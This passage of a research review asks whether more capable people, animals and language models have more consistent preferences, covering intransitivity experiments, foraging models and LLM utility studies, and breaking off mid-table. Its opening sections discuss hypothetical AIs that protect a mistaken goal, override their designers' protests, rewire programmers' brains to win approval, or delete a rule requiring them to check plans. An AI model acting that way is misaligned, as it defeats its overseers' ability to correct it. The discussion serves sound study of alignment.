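Systematising can also remove the values a person started with. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and then lies whenever it is useful. He worries that an AI could change similarly, for example by systematising its curiosity and liking for new tools into a desire for power over the world. But he expects AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they have less need to simplify. He also acknowledges that the idea is very speculative.

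### Would an AI notice that its goal was a mistake?

Omohundro's argument implies that a machine with a badly designed goal would protect that goal. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the machine would correct it instead. The title refers to an imaginary AI whose designers tell it to maximise human happiness. The AI puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they want it or not, and ignores its designers' protests.

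Loosemore thinks such an AI would contain a contradiction. It would know that its reasoning could go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its information is incomplete and it has to cut its searches short. Yet it would treat its conclusion about the drip as beyond question. An AI clever enough to overpower humanity would surely notice this, and he expects it would redesign itself so that many weak considerations influenced each decision, which is how he thinks human minds work. The AI would then probably reject a plan that clashed with nearly everything else it knew.

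Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's earlier reply to similar arguments. Yudkowsky says that people imagine a ghost in the machine, which reads the AI's program and overrules the parts its designers got wrong. But the AI has no standards beyond those its program gives it. It may understand exactly what the designers meant, yet have no goal that doing it would serve. A salesman may know that his firm introduced a bonus to encourage good service, and still earn it by selling people things they don't need. He does this because he wants the money, not because his beliefs about the bonus are false or contradictory.

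This seems to me the right place to press Loosemore's argument, because being fallible about facts is different from having the wrong goal.

If the AI's goal is to make people happy in the sense its designers meant, their protest is evidence that it has misunderstood them, and an AI that knows it makes mistakes should listen. If its goal is only to raise dopamine levels, the protest shows that the designers are upset but is no evidence that the drip won't work.

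The programmers could add a rule that the AI must check its plans with them. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good idea, but warns that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. His objection works if the rule forbids the AI to act without permission, but not if the AI only has the goal of getting the programmers' approval, because rewiring their brains is one way to get it.

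A rule about checking could also create a real conflict if the AI had one goal to maximise happiness by any means and another to do only what its designers allowed. The AI might well notice the conflict and change itself. Loosemore expects it to make the checking rule as secure as possible, but deleting the rule would remove the conflict just as well.

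## Are more intelligent people and animals more consistent?

If intelligence makes agents more consistent, more intelligent people should make fewer inconsistent choices than other people, and people should make fewer than birds. This is hard to test. Someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday might have inconsistent values, but she might also have chosen by mistake, changed her mind, or needed to stay awake on Tuesday.

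### Choosing in a circle

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed the best-known demonstration that people's preferences can be circular. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he asked students to choose between pairs of these gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
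| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance of winning when comparing a with e.

Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. If we count the gamble someone chose more than half the time as the one they preferred, six of the eight had intransitive preferences. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but e over a in 85%.

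In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Many went by intellect when the gap was large and by the other scores when it was small, which again produced circles. None of them noticed the circles. One said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices". The rule is reasonable if the scores are unreliable, because a gap of three points may mean nothing. But several negligible gaps can add up to a large one, as in Minsky's rule about nearness.

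### A different building every day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that Tversky's students may have had transitive preferences that changed from one moment to the next. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. She has a consistent ranking each day, but over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her combined choices are circular for the same reason that the company board's majority votes were.

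Some patterns can't come from changing rankings, however. Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. On at most 10% of days he ranks B above A, and on at most 10% he ranks C above B. On the remaining days, at least 80%, he must rank A above C. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, he must sometimes have had circular preferences or made mistakes. In general, if P(A, B) is the share of occasions on which someone picks A over B, a person who always has some transitive ranking must satisfy

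$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1$$

For this adviser, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students violated at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. The student who chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time violated six inequalities, but someone whose rankings changed while staying transitive could have violated them by at least as much about a third of the time.

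They also repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected in advance, using three sets of gambles, one with updated cash prizes, another with cash prizes, and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the inequalities significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same student. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that other attempts to repeat Tversky's result also failed, including *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007).

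Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disagrees with Regenwetter and colleagues about why choices vary. Their model assumes that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice, while his assumes that people have stable preferences within a block of trials but sometimes make errors. The disagreement matters for the statistics, but neither model gives much reason to think that circular preferences are common.

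Changing preferences can still do harm. Like Grace's software assistant, an agent can have transitive preferences at every moment and still trade away on Tuesday what it paid for on Monday. The adviser avoids this because her ranking changes for a good reason, the length of the walk, but a student who wavers between two gambles may not have a good reason.

### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

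Neither experiment compared more intelligent people with less intelligent ones. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) comes closer, with a much larger sample of 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each person divided points between two accounts in 25 problems. The computer then picked one problem and one account at random and paid out the points in that account at 25 cents each.

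Suppose that in one problem a woman can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a mixture at the same rate of two blue for one red. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another problem the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. These choices conflict:

1. In the first problem she could have had 40 blue and 30 red. She chose 20 blue and 40 red instead, so she must like that at least as much, and therefore more than 40 blue and 20 red.
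2. In the second problem she could have had 20 blue and 60 red. She chose 40 blue and 20 red instead, so she must like that more than 20 blue and 40 red.

No utility function that values extra points fits both choices. The researchers measured how serious such conflicts are by calculating how much they would have to shrink every budget to make the conflicts disappear. Here they would have to shrink each budget by 20%, because in each problem the mixture she chose in the other one would have cost only 80% of her budget. Her score would be 0.8, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

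The average score was 0.881. Scores were 3.3 percentage points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for people with less education, and 5.1 points lower for older people. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though its 50 problems gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

These differences suggest a link with ability, but the direct evidence for one is weak. The researchers also had results for 467 participants from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between this test and the consistency score was 0.193, so scores on one account for less than 4% of the variation in the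 other. Consistency also may not be a single trait. A separate experiment had measured how often 624 of the same people seemed to choose at random, and the correlation between that measure and the consistency score was only 0.178.

The link with wealth was stronger. Choi and colleagues studied the person who managed the finances in each of 517 households. When that person's consistency was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount by which people differ), the household had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. The estimate hardly changed when they also adjusted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

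This makes it less likely that one of those factors explains the link, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people rich. The same care and skill with numbers could help someone to score well and to manage money. Wealth might also give people more practice at financial choices. Households with more consistent managers were more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law strongly favours. This suggests that skill plays a part, because knowing about the tax advantage takes financial knowledge, which people can't gain just by eliminating circular preferences. To show that consistency itself matters, researchers would have to make some people more consistent and see whether they became richer than the others.

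The experiment also included 29 people who were consistent but foolish. They put nearly all their points in the same account every time. They could get perfect consistency scores this way, but each account was equally likely to pay out, so they were often buying the more expensive points for no reason.

### Mistakes that clever people share

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested a wider range of errors in seven studies and found that many well-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included two forms of inconsistency. One was framing, in which wording changes people's choices, as it did for the patient deciding about an operation. The other was the conjunction effect, in which people think it more likely that a woman is a bank clerk and a feminist than that she is a bank clerk.

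More able people did better at some other tasks and were less prone to probability matching, for example. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, many people guess red 70% of the time, and they are right 58% of the time on average. They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed red.

The results depend heavily on whether each person sees one version of a problem or both. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that effects like framing are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version. Such experiments can show that a group responds to the wording, but they give no one the chance to notice a conflict between their own answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave people both versions and compared those who enjoy thinking hard with those who don't, which isn't the same as comparing intelligence. The wording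 of the first version affected both groups equally, but people who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent when they answered the second.

So thinking harder seems to have helped people make their second answer fit their first, without making the first any less dependent on the wording. The view they settled on therefore depended on which version they saw first, just as the favourite of the woman who repaired her ranking of three cities depended on where she began.

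Broader tests of rationality show a closer link with intelligence. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and the ability that several rationality tests had in common. Ritchie (2017) points out that a long test of rational thinking that Stanovich himself helped develop correlates at 0.695 with a short set of verbal tests, so the two share nearly half their variation. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports a twin study that found an even closer link.

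These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. The broad tests measure knowledge of probability and puzzle-solving as well as consistency, and intelligence helps people solve puzzles. The studies of separate biases used university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, and this makes any correlation look smaller. More intelligent people probably are somewhat more consistent, especially when they can see that two of their answers clash. But many people of above-average intelligence have the common inconsistencies too.

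### What inconsistency has cost people

In the 2010 paper *Inconsistency Pays?*, the economists Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave 881 people 72 choices between sums of money at different dates or with different risks. People who contradicted themselves had higher expected earnings on average than people who didn't, because most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. For example, if people faced ten choices between $100 now and $120 in a few months, someone who always took the money now would get $1,000, while someone who waited half the time would get $1,100.

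This shows that consistency isn't a good guide to how much money people make, but not that inconsistency helped anyone get what they wanted. The impatient person may really prefer $100 now, in which case she got what she wanted every time. The person who wavered sometimes chose wrongly by any fixed standard of his own. The same caution applies to the wealthy Dutch households, since not everyone wants to be as rich as possible.

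In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that violating rules like transitivity harms people. They found little, and little evidence that people would fail to learn if it did harm them. A 1990 experiment by the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu supports the idea that people would learn. Its participants chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the second. The experimenters repeatedly sold them the second gamble, swapped it for the first, and bought the first back for less. Most people stopped making these trades after losing money a few times.

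The lack of evidence could mean that inconsistency does little harm, or that few researchers have measured the harm. By Choi and colleagues' score, which is a rough measure, the average participant could have done as well by her own standards with up to 12% less money, although part of this must reflect careless clicking. Burgoyne cites studies in which people with poor decision-making skills were more likely to go bankrupt, though those skills include much more than consistency.

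People also sometimes make mistakes even when they would earn money by avoiding them. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered some of 1,236 students in Nairobi very large rewards for correct answers on tasks that people usually get wrong. One task tested base-rate neglect, in which people judge how likely something is without considering how common it is in general. The students offered these rewards spent 40% longer on the tasks but did only slightly better or no better, because they didn't know they were wrong. Chu and Chu's participants probably learned because they could see themselves losing money. People might go a lifetime without correcting a mistake whose cost they don't notice, such as paying slightly too much for insurance every year.

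### Jays and slime moulds

If consistency rose steadily with intelligence, animals would be less consistent than people, and the simplest animals would be the least consistent. The biologist Thomas Waite tested grey jays, clever relatives of the crow that store food in thousands of places and find it again. He offered them one raisin a short way into a wire tube, two raisins further in, or three further in still. Going deeper probably feels more dangerous to a bird. The jays tended to prefer one raisin to two and two to three, but not one to three. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, four of the 12 birds still showed statistically significant violations of the inequalities used to test for consistent preferences, a far higher share than among the students the researchers had tested.

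The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, on the other hand, is a single cell with no brain that avoids light and creeps towards food. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) let slime moulds choose between patches that differed in food and brightness, and found that their preferences were transitive. But the moulds were inconsistent in another way. They chose about equally often between a moderately good patch in the dark and a richer one in the light. When the researchers added a poor patch in the dark, the moulds hardly ever chose it, but they now chose the moderately good dark patch much more often than the light one. People do something similar when an unattractive third product makes them more likely to choose one of the other two.

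A cell without a brain did better on transitivity than a bird with an excellent memory. The two were tested in different experiments with different rewards, so the results don't justify ranking the species. But they show that an organism needs hardly any intelligence to have transitive preferences over a few options, and that a fairly intelligent animal can lack them.

### A circle that brings in the most food

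To do as well as possible, an animal may even need to choose in a circle, taking food A over B, B over C, and C over A. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues showed this with mathematical models of foraging. In a model that McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston published in 2014, the animal maximises the food it gains over time, and the foods it can see now are evidence about what it will find soon.

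A simplified example shows how this leads to a circle. An animal can eat a nut, an insect or a berry. The nut gives 10 units of energy and takes ten minutes to open, the insect gives 6 units and takes four minutes, and the berry gives 3 units and takes two minutes. If the animal finishes early, it spends the rest of the ten minutes looking for other food. Berries grow only when food is plentiful, so the animal finds 1 unit a minute elsewhere when there are berries around, and only half a unit a minute when there aren't.

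| Foods on offer | Energy in ten minutes, by first choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nut, insect | Nut 10; insect 6 + 3 = 9 | Nut |
| Insect, berry | Insect 6 + 6 = 12; berry 3 + 8 = 11 | Insect |
| Nut, berry | Nut 10; berry 3 + 8 = 11 | Berry |
| Nut, insect, berry | Nut 10; insect 12; berry 11 | Insect |

The animal should choose the nut over the insect, the insect over the berry, and the berry over the nut. Adding a berry should also make it switch from the nut to the insect, even though it doesn't eat the berry. An animal with a fixed ranking of the three foods would get less energy in at least one of these situations.

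The animal is choosing between ways of spending ten minutes, and it always takes the one with the most energy. If an experimenter recorded the options only as "nut", "insect" and "berry", that description would make the animal's preferences look circular. By Gustafsson's standard, the finer description is legitimate, because it is rational to care about the extra energy.

In an earlier model by Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer (2007), the animal expects to face the same two options again. If one is a dangerous place with plenty of food, the animal can feed today at a safe place with little food, because it can go to the dangerous place later if it comes close to starving. The value of the safe place therefore depends on the animal's other option.

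Hunger can also produce choices that look inconsistent. In experiments with starlings, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik (2004) found that an extra option seemed to change which of two others the birds preferred. But the extra option had changed how much the birds had eaten, and when the researchers gave them food to make up the difference, the effect disappeared. Berg and Gigerenzer's *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (2006) concludes from the work of Kacelnik and his colleagues that satisfying economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal to behave adaptively. It clearly isn't sufficient, since an animal that always preferred poisonous berries to safe ones would be consistent.

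The foraging models show how jays could choose in a circle and still do well, but they don't show that Waite's jays were doing this. Testing that would require checking whether the options a jay sees in the wild predict what it will find later. The rule also works only as long as those options are reliable signals. If an experimenter put out berries in a season when food was scarce, the animal would take a berry instead of the nut and get 3 + 4 = 7 units of energy instead of 10.

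## Do more capable language models have more consistent preferences?

Language models are a convenient way to test the prediction that preferences become more consistent as ability grows. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting full, as jays do, or bored, as students do. Researchers can start a new conversation for each question, so the model can't adjust an answer to fit an earlier one. They can also compare dozens of models whose abilities differ more widely than those of Tversky's students, who all went to Harvard. In these studies, a preference is a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

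### Thousands of choices between two options

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Later studies have adapted their method, which has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and make it answer with one letter.
2. Repeat the question, usually ten times, then swap the two outcomes and do the same again. Count how often the model picks each outcome.
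3. Take random sets of three outcomes and check whether the model's choices go round in a circle.
4. Give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the numbers fit the choices as well as possible. Then check whether they also predict choices left out of the fitting.

In the third step, a model that answered at random would have circular preferences 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairs form a circle. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time, and the share fell sharply as models became more capable.

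The fourth step has to allow for wavering, because a model may pick the kayak eight times out of ten. Mazeika and colleagues assume that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². To predict how often the model picks x over y, they first compare the gap between the two means with the amount of variation:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

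The predicted share is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a horse has a mean of 0, a kayak 1 and a furnished flat 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, the flat over the kayak 84% of the time, and the flat over the horse 98% of the time. If the model usually picked the horse over the flat, no set of means and variances could fit all three results.

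The fit improved steadily with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates. This requires a model's values to be consistent with its beliefs about who is likely to win.

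The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore help predict a model's answers outside the forced choices, though many answers don't match them.

### When a model always picks A

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. But it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that when a model has to choose, always picking the same letter indicates indifference. As evidence, they found that utilities fitted many models' choices much better when the researchers averaged each model's choices over both orders, which counts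 "always A" as a tie.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested position bias more directly by offering 12 models two identical investment portfolios. Most of the models nearly always chose the same label; GPT-4o, for instance, did so more than 99% of the time. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and a model that has to name a label needs some way to pick one.

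Answering "A" in both orders needn't mean exact indifference. Suppose GPT-4o prefers $3,100 to $3,000 but would also answer "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car. It would then have a preferential gap, like the woman with job offers in Oslo and Lisbon. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming more complete, but a test that forces an answer to every question can't easily distinguish a gap from a tie.

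A position bias could also lose GPT-4o money if someone else chooses the order of the options. A dealer could offer to sell it the car for $3,100, listing the car first, then offer to buy the car back for $3,000, listing the money first. If GPT-4o picked the first option, "A", both times, it would lose $100. This is Chang's money pump for people with preferential gaps. With a record of what it had turned down, the model could avoid the loss, but in these experiments every question starts a new conversation.

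### Models that had to do the work

People don't always act on the preferences they state, and the same may be true of models. So in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of everyday questions, mostly from Quora, and had to pick one from each pair and answer it. In another, each model chose between realistic work tasks from nine industries and started on the one it picked. The researchers stopped it after a few hundred words to save money, but hadn't told it they would.

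The models had clear preferences. For example, they generally preferred explaining a concept to making an ethical judgement, and scientific and technical work to real estate. On the everyday questions, more capable models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between a model's score on a broad index of capability and the logarithm of its share of circular preferences was −0.67. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding, using different options and choices that had consequences.

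The result for the work tasks is much less secure because of position bias. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted circles in the raw choices. If a model always picked whichever task came first, its choices would look random, and about a quarter of the sets of three tasks would form circles. Some models came close to this, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had 257 to 1 odds of picking the first of two equally attractive work tasks.

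Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the seven models that had a strong position bias, meaning they would pick one position at least 76% of the time between otherwise equal options. For everyday questions, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For the work tasks, it was −0.25, which could easily arise by chance among the 13 remaining models. This doesn't rule out a trend, because the excluded models included four of the six least capable, and a narrower range of ability makes any correlation harder to detect, as it did in the studies of university students.

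Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model because they think circular choices are incoherent whether they come from a position bias or from conflicting values. That is fair if we want to know how a model will behave, since a user with two tasks has to mention one first. But if we want to know whether its values conflict, counting an "always A" answer as a preference for the first task will give the wrong result, because a model with no preference between any of the tasks would seem to have thoroughly circular preferences.

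Part of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering rather than from capability in general. In this study, models that can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer had much smaller position biases than the others, about a quarter as large on average on the work tasks. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable all reasoned or could choose to. Reasoning can't explain the earlier results, because Mazeika and colleagues' models had to answer at once with a single letter.

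According to Wang and colleagues, Yamin and others (2026) also measured language models' revealed preferences, compared them with the models' stated ones, and found only moderate internal coherence.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

Before writing each word or part of a word, a language model calculates a probability for everything it could write next. Buchanan and Foster used these probabilities to measure how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. They read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" directly from seven models that anyone can download. For the other five, including GPT-4o and two Claude models, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. None of the 12 models reasoned before answering.

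Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. One question offered a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. After correcting for position bias, Buchanan and Foster found that every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Transitivity held in 86% of the cases that tested it for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and in all of them for four other models. These were easy choices, however, since only two numbers mattered and a model could avoid circular preferences by following a simple rule for trading one off against the other.

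The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. This shouldn't affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original portfolios to the other, but it did, just as a poor patch of food changed the slime moulds' choices. Buchanan and Foster's score for this is 1 if the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stay the same, and it falls towards 0 as they change more. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which means the odds changed about fifteenfold. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a change of about 17%.

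Larger models often did worse on this test than smaller ones from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 0.920 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 (8B and 14B) | 0.644 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o (mini and full size) | 0.586 | 0.301 |

The score partly penalises models for having strong preferences. An extra percentage point of return raised the odds that Llama 3.1 8B would choose a portfolio by only 3 or 4%, but roughly quadrupled them for Gemma 4. A model that barely distinguishes between portfolios has little preference for the extra portfolio to disturb. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o responded less strongly to returns than GPT-4o mini and still scored lower. The extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and seldom which one it preferred. A model could therefore score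 badly here without having circular preferences.

### Seven steps up a ladder

Utilities that fit a model's preferences over a fixed list of options may not predict its preferences over new ones. Suppose a model prefers a recession to a flood, and the fitted utilities reflect this. It might still prefer the same flood to a milder recession that wasn't on the list. Its preferences would then be circular, because it presumably prefers the milder recession to the worse one. We couldn't detect this without adding the milder recession to the list.

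In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistencies like this. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a brief dip. People and a second language model checked the ladders, and the researchers kept 100. They compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, asking each question ten times in each order.

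This gives a seven-point curve for each ladder and alternative. The model should choose a better step over the same alternative at least as often as a worse one, so a curve passes the test if it never falls. The three possible curves below show how many times out of 20 a model picks each step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
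| Curve with a dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Flat curve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show the share that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

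The mid-sized model beat the largest one both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. GPT-5.4 had tied for the highest capability score among Wang and colleagues' 20 models, but here it scored slightly lower than Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable of the 20, which scored 60%. Claude Opus 4.6, another highly capable model, came first with 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't simply grow with scale. They suggest that small models may benefit from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, but they didn't test this.

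When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time. The models failed because they didn't apply that judgement consistently when comparing the steps with something else. This resembles people's inconsistent answers about whales and hair. Each answer may seem right on its own, and nothing prompts the model to check it against the others.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the score of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. GPT-5.4's gains may partly reflect flat curves, which pass the test because they never fall. Ajayi and colleagues used a separate statistical test to find curves with a reliable upward trend. With reasoning on, the share of such curves fell for all three sizes, for example from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano. Similarly, only 58% of Opus 4.6's curves showed a reliable trend when it reasoned,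 although it had the best score for never falling. A flat curve can be sensible, since someone might prefer any recession, however deep, to an asteroid strike. But a model that ignored the differences between the steps would also produce a flat curve.

The models were also more consistent about some subjects than others. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% on questions about life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models learn contradictory values on subjects about which people disagree. That is plausible, but the average for life and species comes from only four ladders, and the one for personal freedom from three.

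### How far apart are the results?

A model that fails a quarter of its curves may not be much less consistent than one with almost no circles, because the two tests set different standards. A curve has six steps up, and a single fall fails it. If each step had an independent 5% chance of going the wrong way, only about 74% of curves would pass, almost exactly GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. By the same calculation, the largest model's score of 41.3% without reasoning corresponds to about 14% of steps going wrong.

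The options on a ladder are also much more similar. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 might be a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, which are easy to rank. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ so little that a small effect of wording can reverse their order. A model can also fail the ladder test without having circular preferences. If it picks one step 18 times out of 20 and the next step 17 times, it fails even though it clearly prefers both to the alternative.

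Position bias can also produce failures. Suppose a model always picks step 4 over an alternative, but answers "A" in both orders when it compares step 5 with the same alternative. Over the two orders combined, it chooses step 4 in 20 out of 20 comparisons and step 5 in 10 out of 20, so the curve falls. This is inconsistent even if "always A" means that the model is indifferent, because step 5 is slightly better than step 4, which the model prefers to the alternative.

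The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the convergent claim. More capable models tend to have fewer circular preferences among clearly different options, both for outcomes they only judge and for everyday questions they have to answer. But they don't reliably keep those preferences when the options change slightly or when someone adds an irrelevant one. On the ladders, a larger model could be less consistent than a smaller one from the same family.

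### Human impatience

Greater capability may even make some preferences less consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. They then compared the choices with exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same percentage of its value each month, and with hyperbolic discounting, as in the case of the woman choosing between 100 and 120 euros.

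GPT-4o's choices fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Across the models with usable results, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as capability increased, and the exponential one fitted worse. If a model kept using the same hyperbolic curve as a payment approached, its preferences could reverse in the same way as hers. The researchers didn't observe any reversals, because they always compared a later sum with one available immediately.

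People also tend to discount hyperbolically, and models learn from text that people wrote. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which they suggest is because the models learned from much of the same data. That data might also explain much of the consistency. A more capable model may have fewer circular preferences because it has learned more accurately how people rank kayaks, money and asteroid strikes, and it may also have learned to discount hyperbolically as they do.

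## Do more capable AI systems pursue goals more consistently?

A language model that ranks outcomes without contradicting itself might still drop one plan for another halfway through a long task. Preference tests wouldn't reveal this, because each question requires only a single answer. To find out whether a system pursues a goal consistently, researchers have to watch it over many steps or give it the same task many times. They have done both, and the results can seem to conflict. When models fail at long tasks, they tend to fail differently each time, yet newer models can finish increasingly long tasks.

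### Sixty entities in order

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He noted that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. He doubted the common assumption that a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly. He tested his theory by surveying people he knew.

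Fourteen volunteers took part, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his theory. He asked those ranking coherence how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

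In Sohl-Dickstein's survey of 11 volunteers, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, whether they were living creatures, institutions or AI models. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* considers his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions. That seems right, since the survey recorded people's opinions and didn't measure anyone's behaviour.

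### A good scale with random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between individual results and their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

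Suppose two kitchen scales each weigh the same bag of flour many times.

| | First scale | Second scale |
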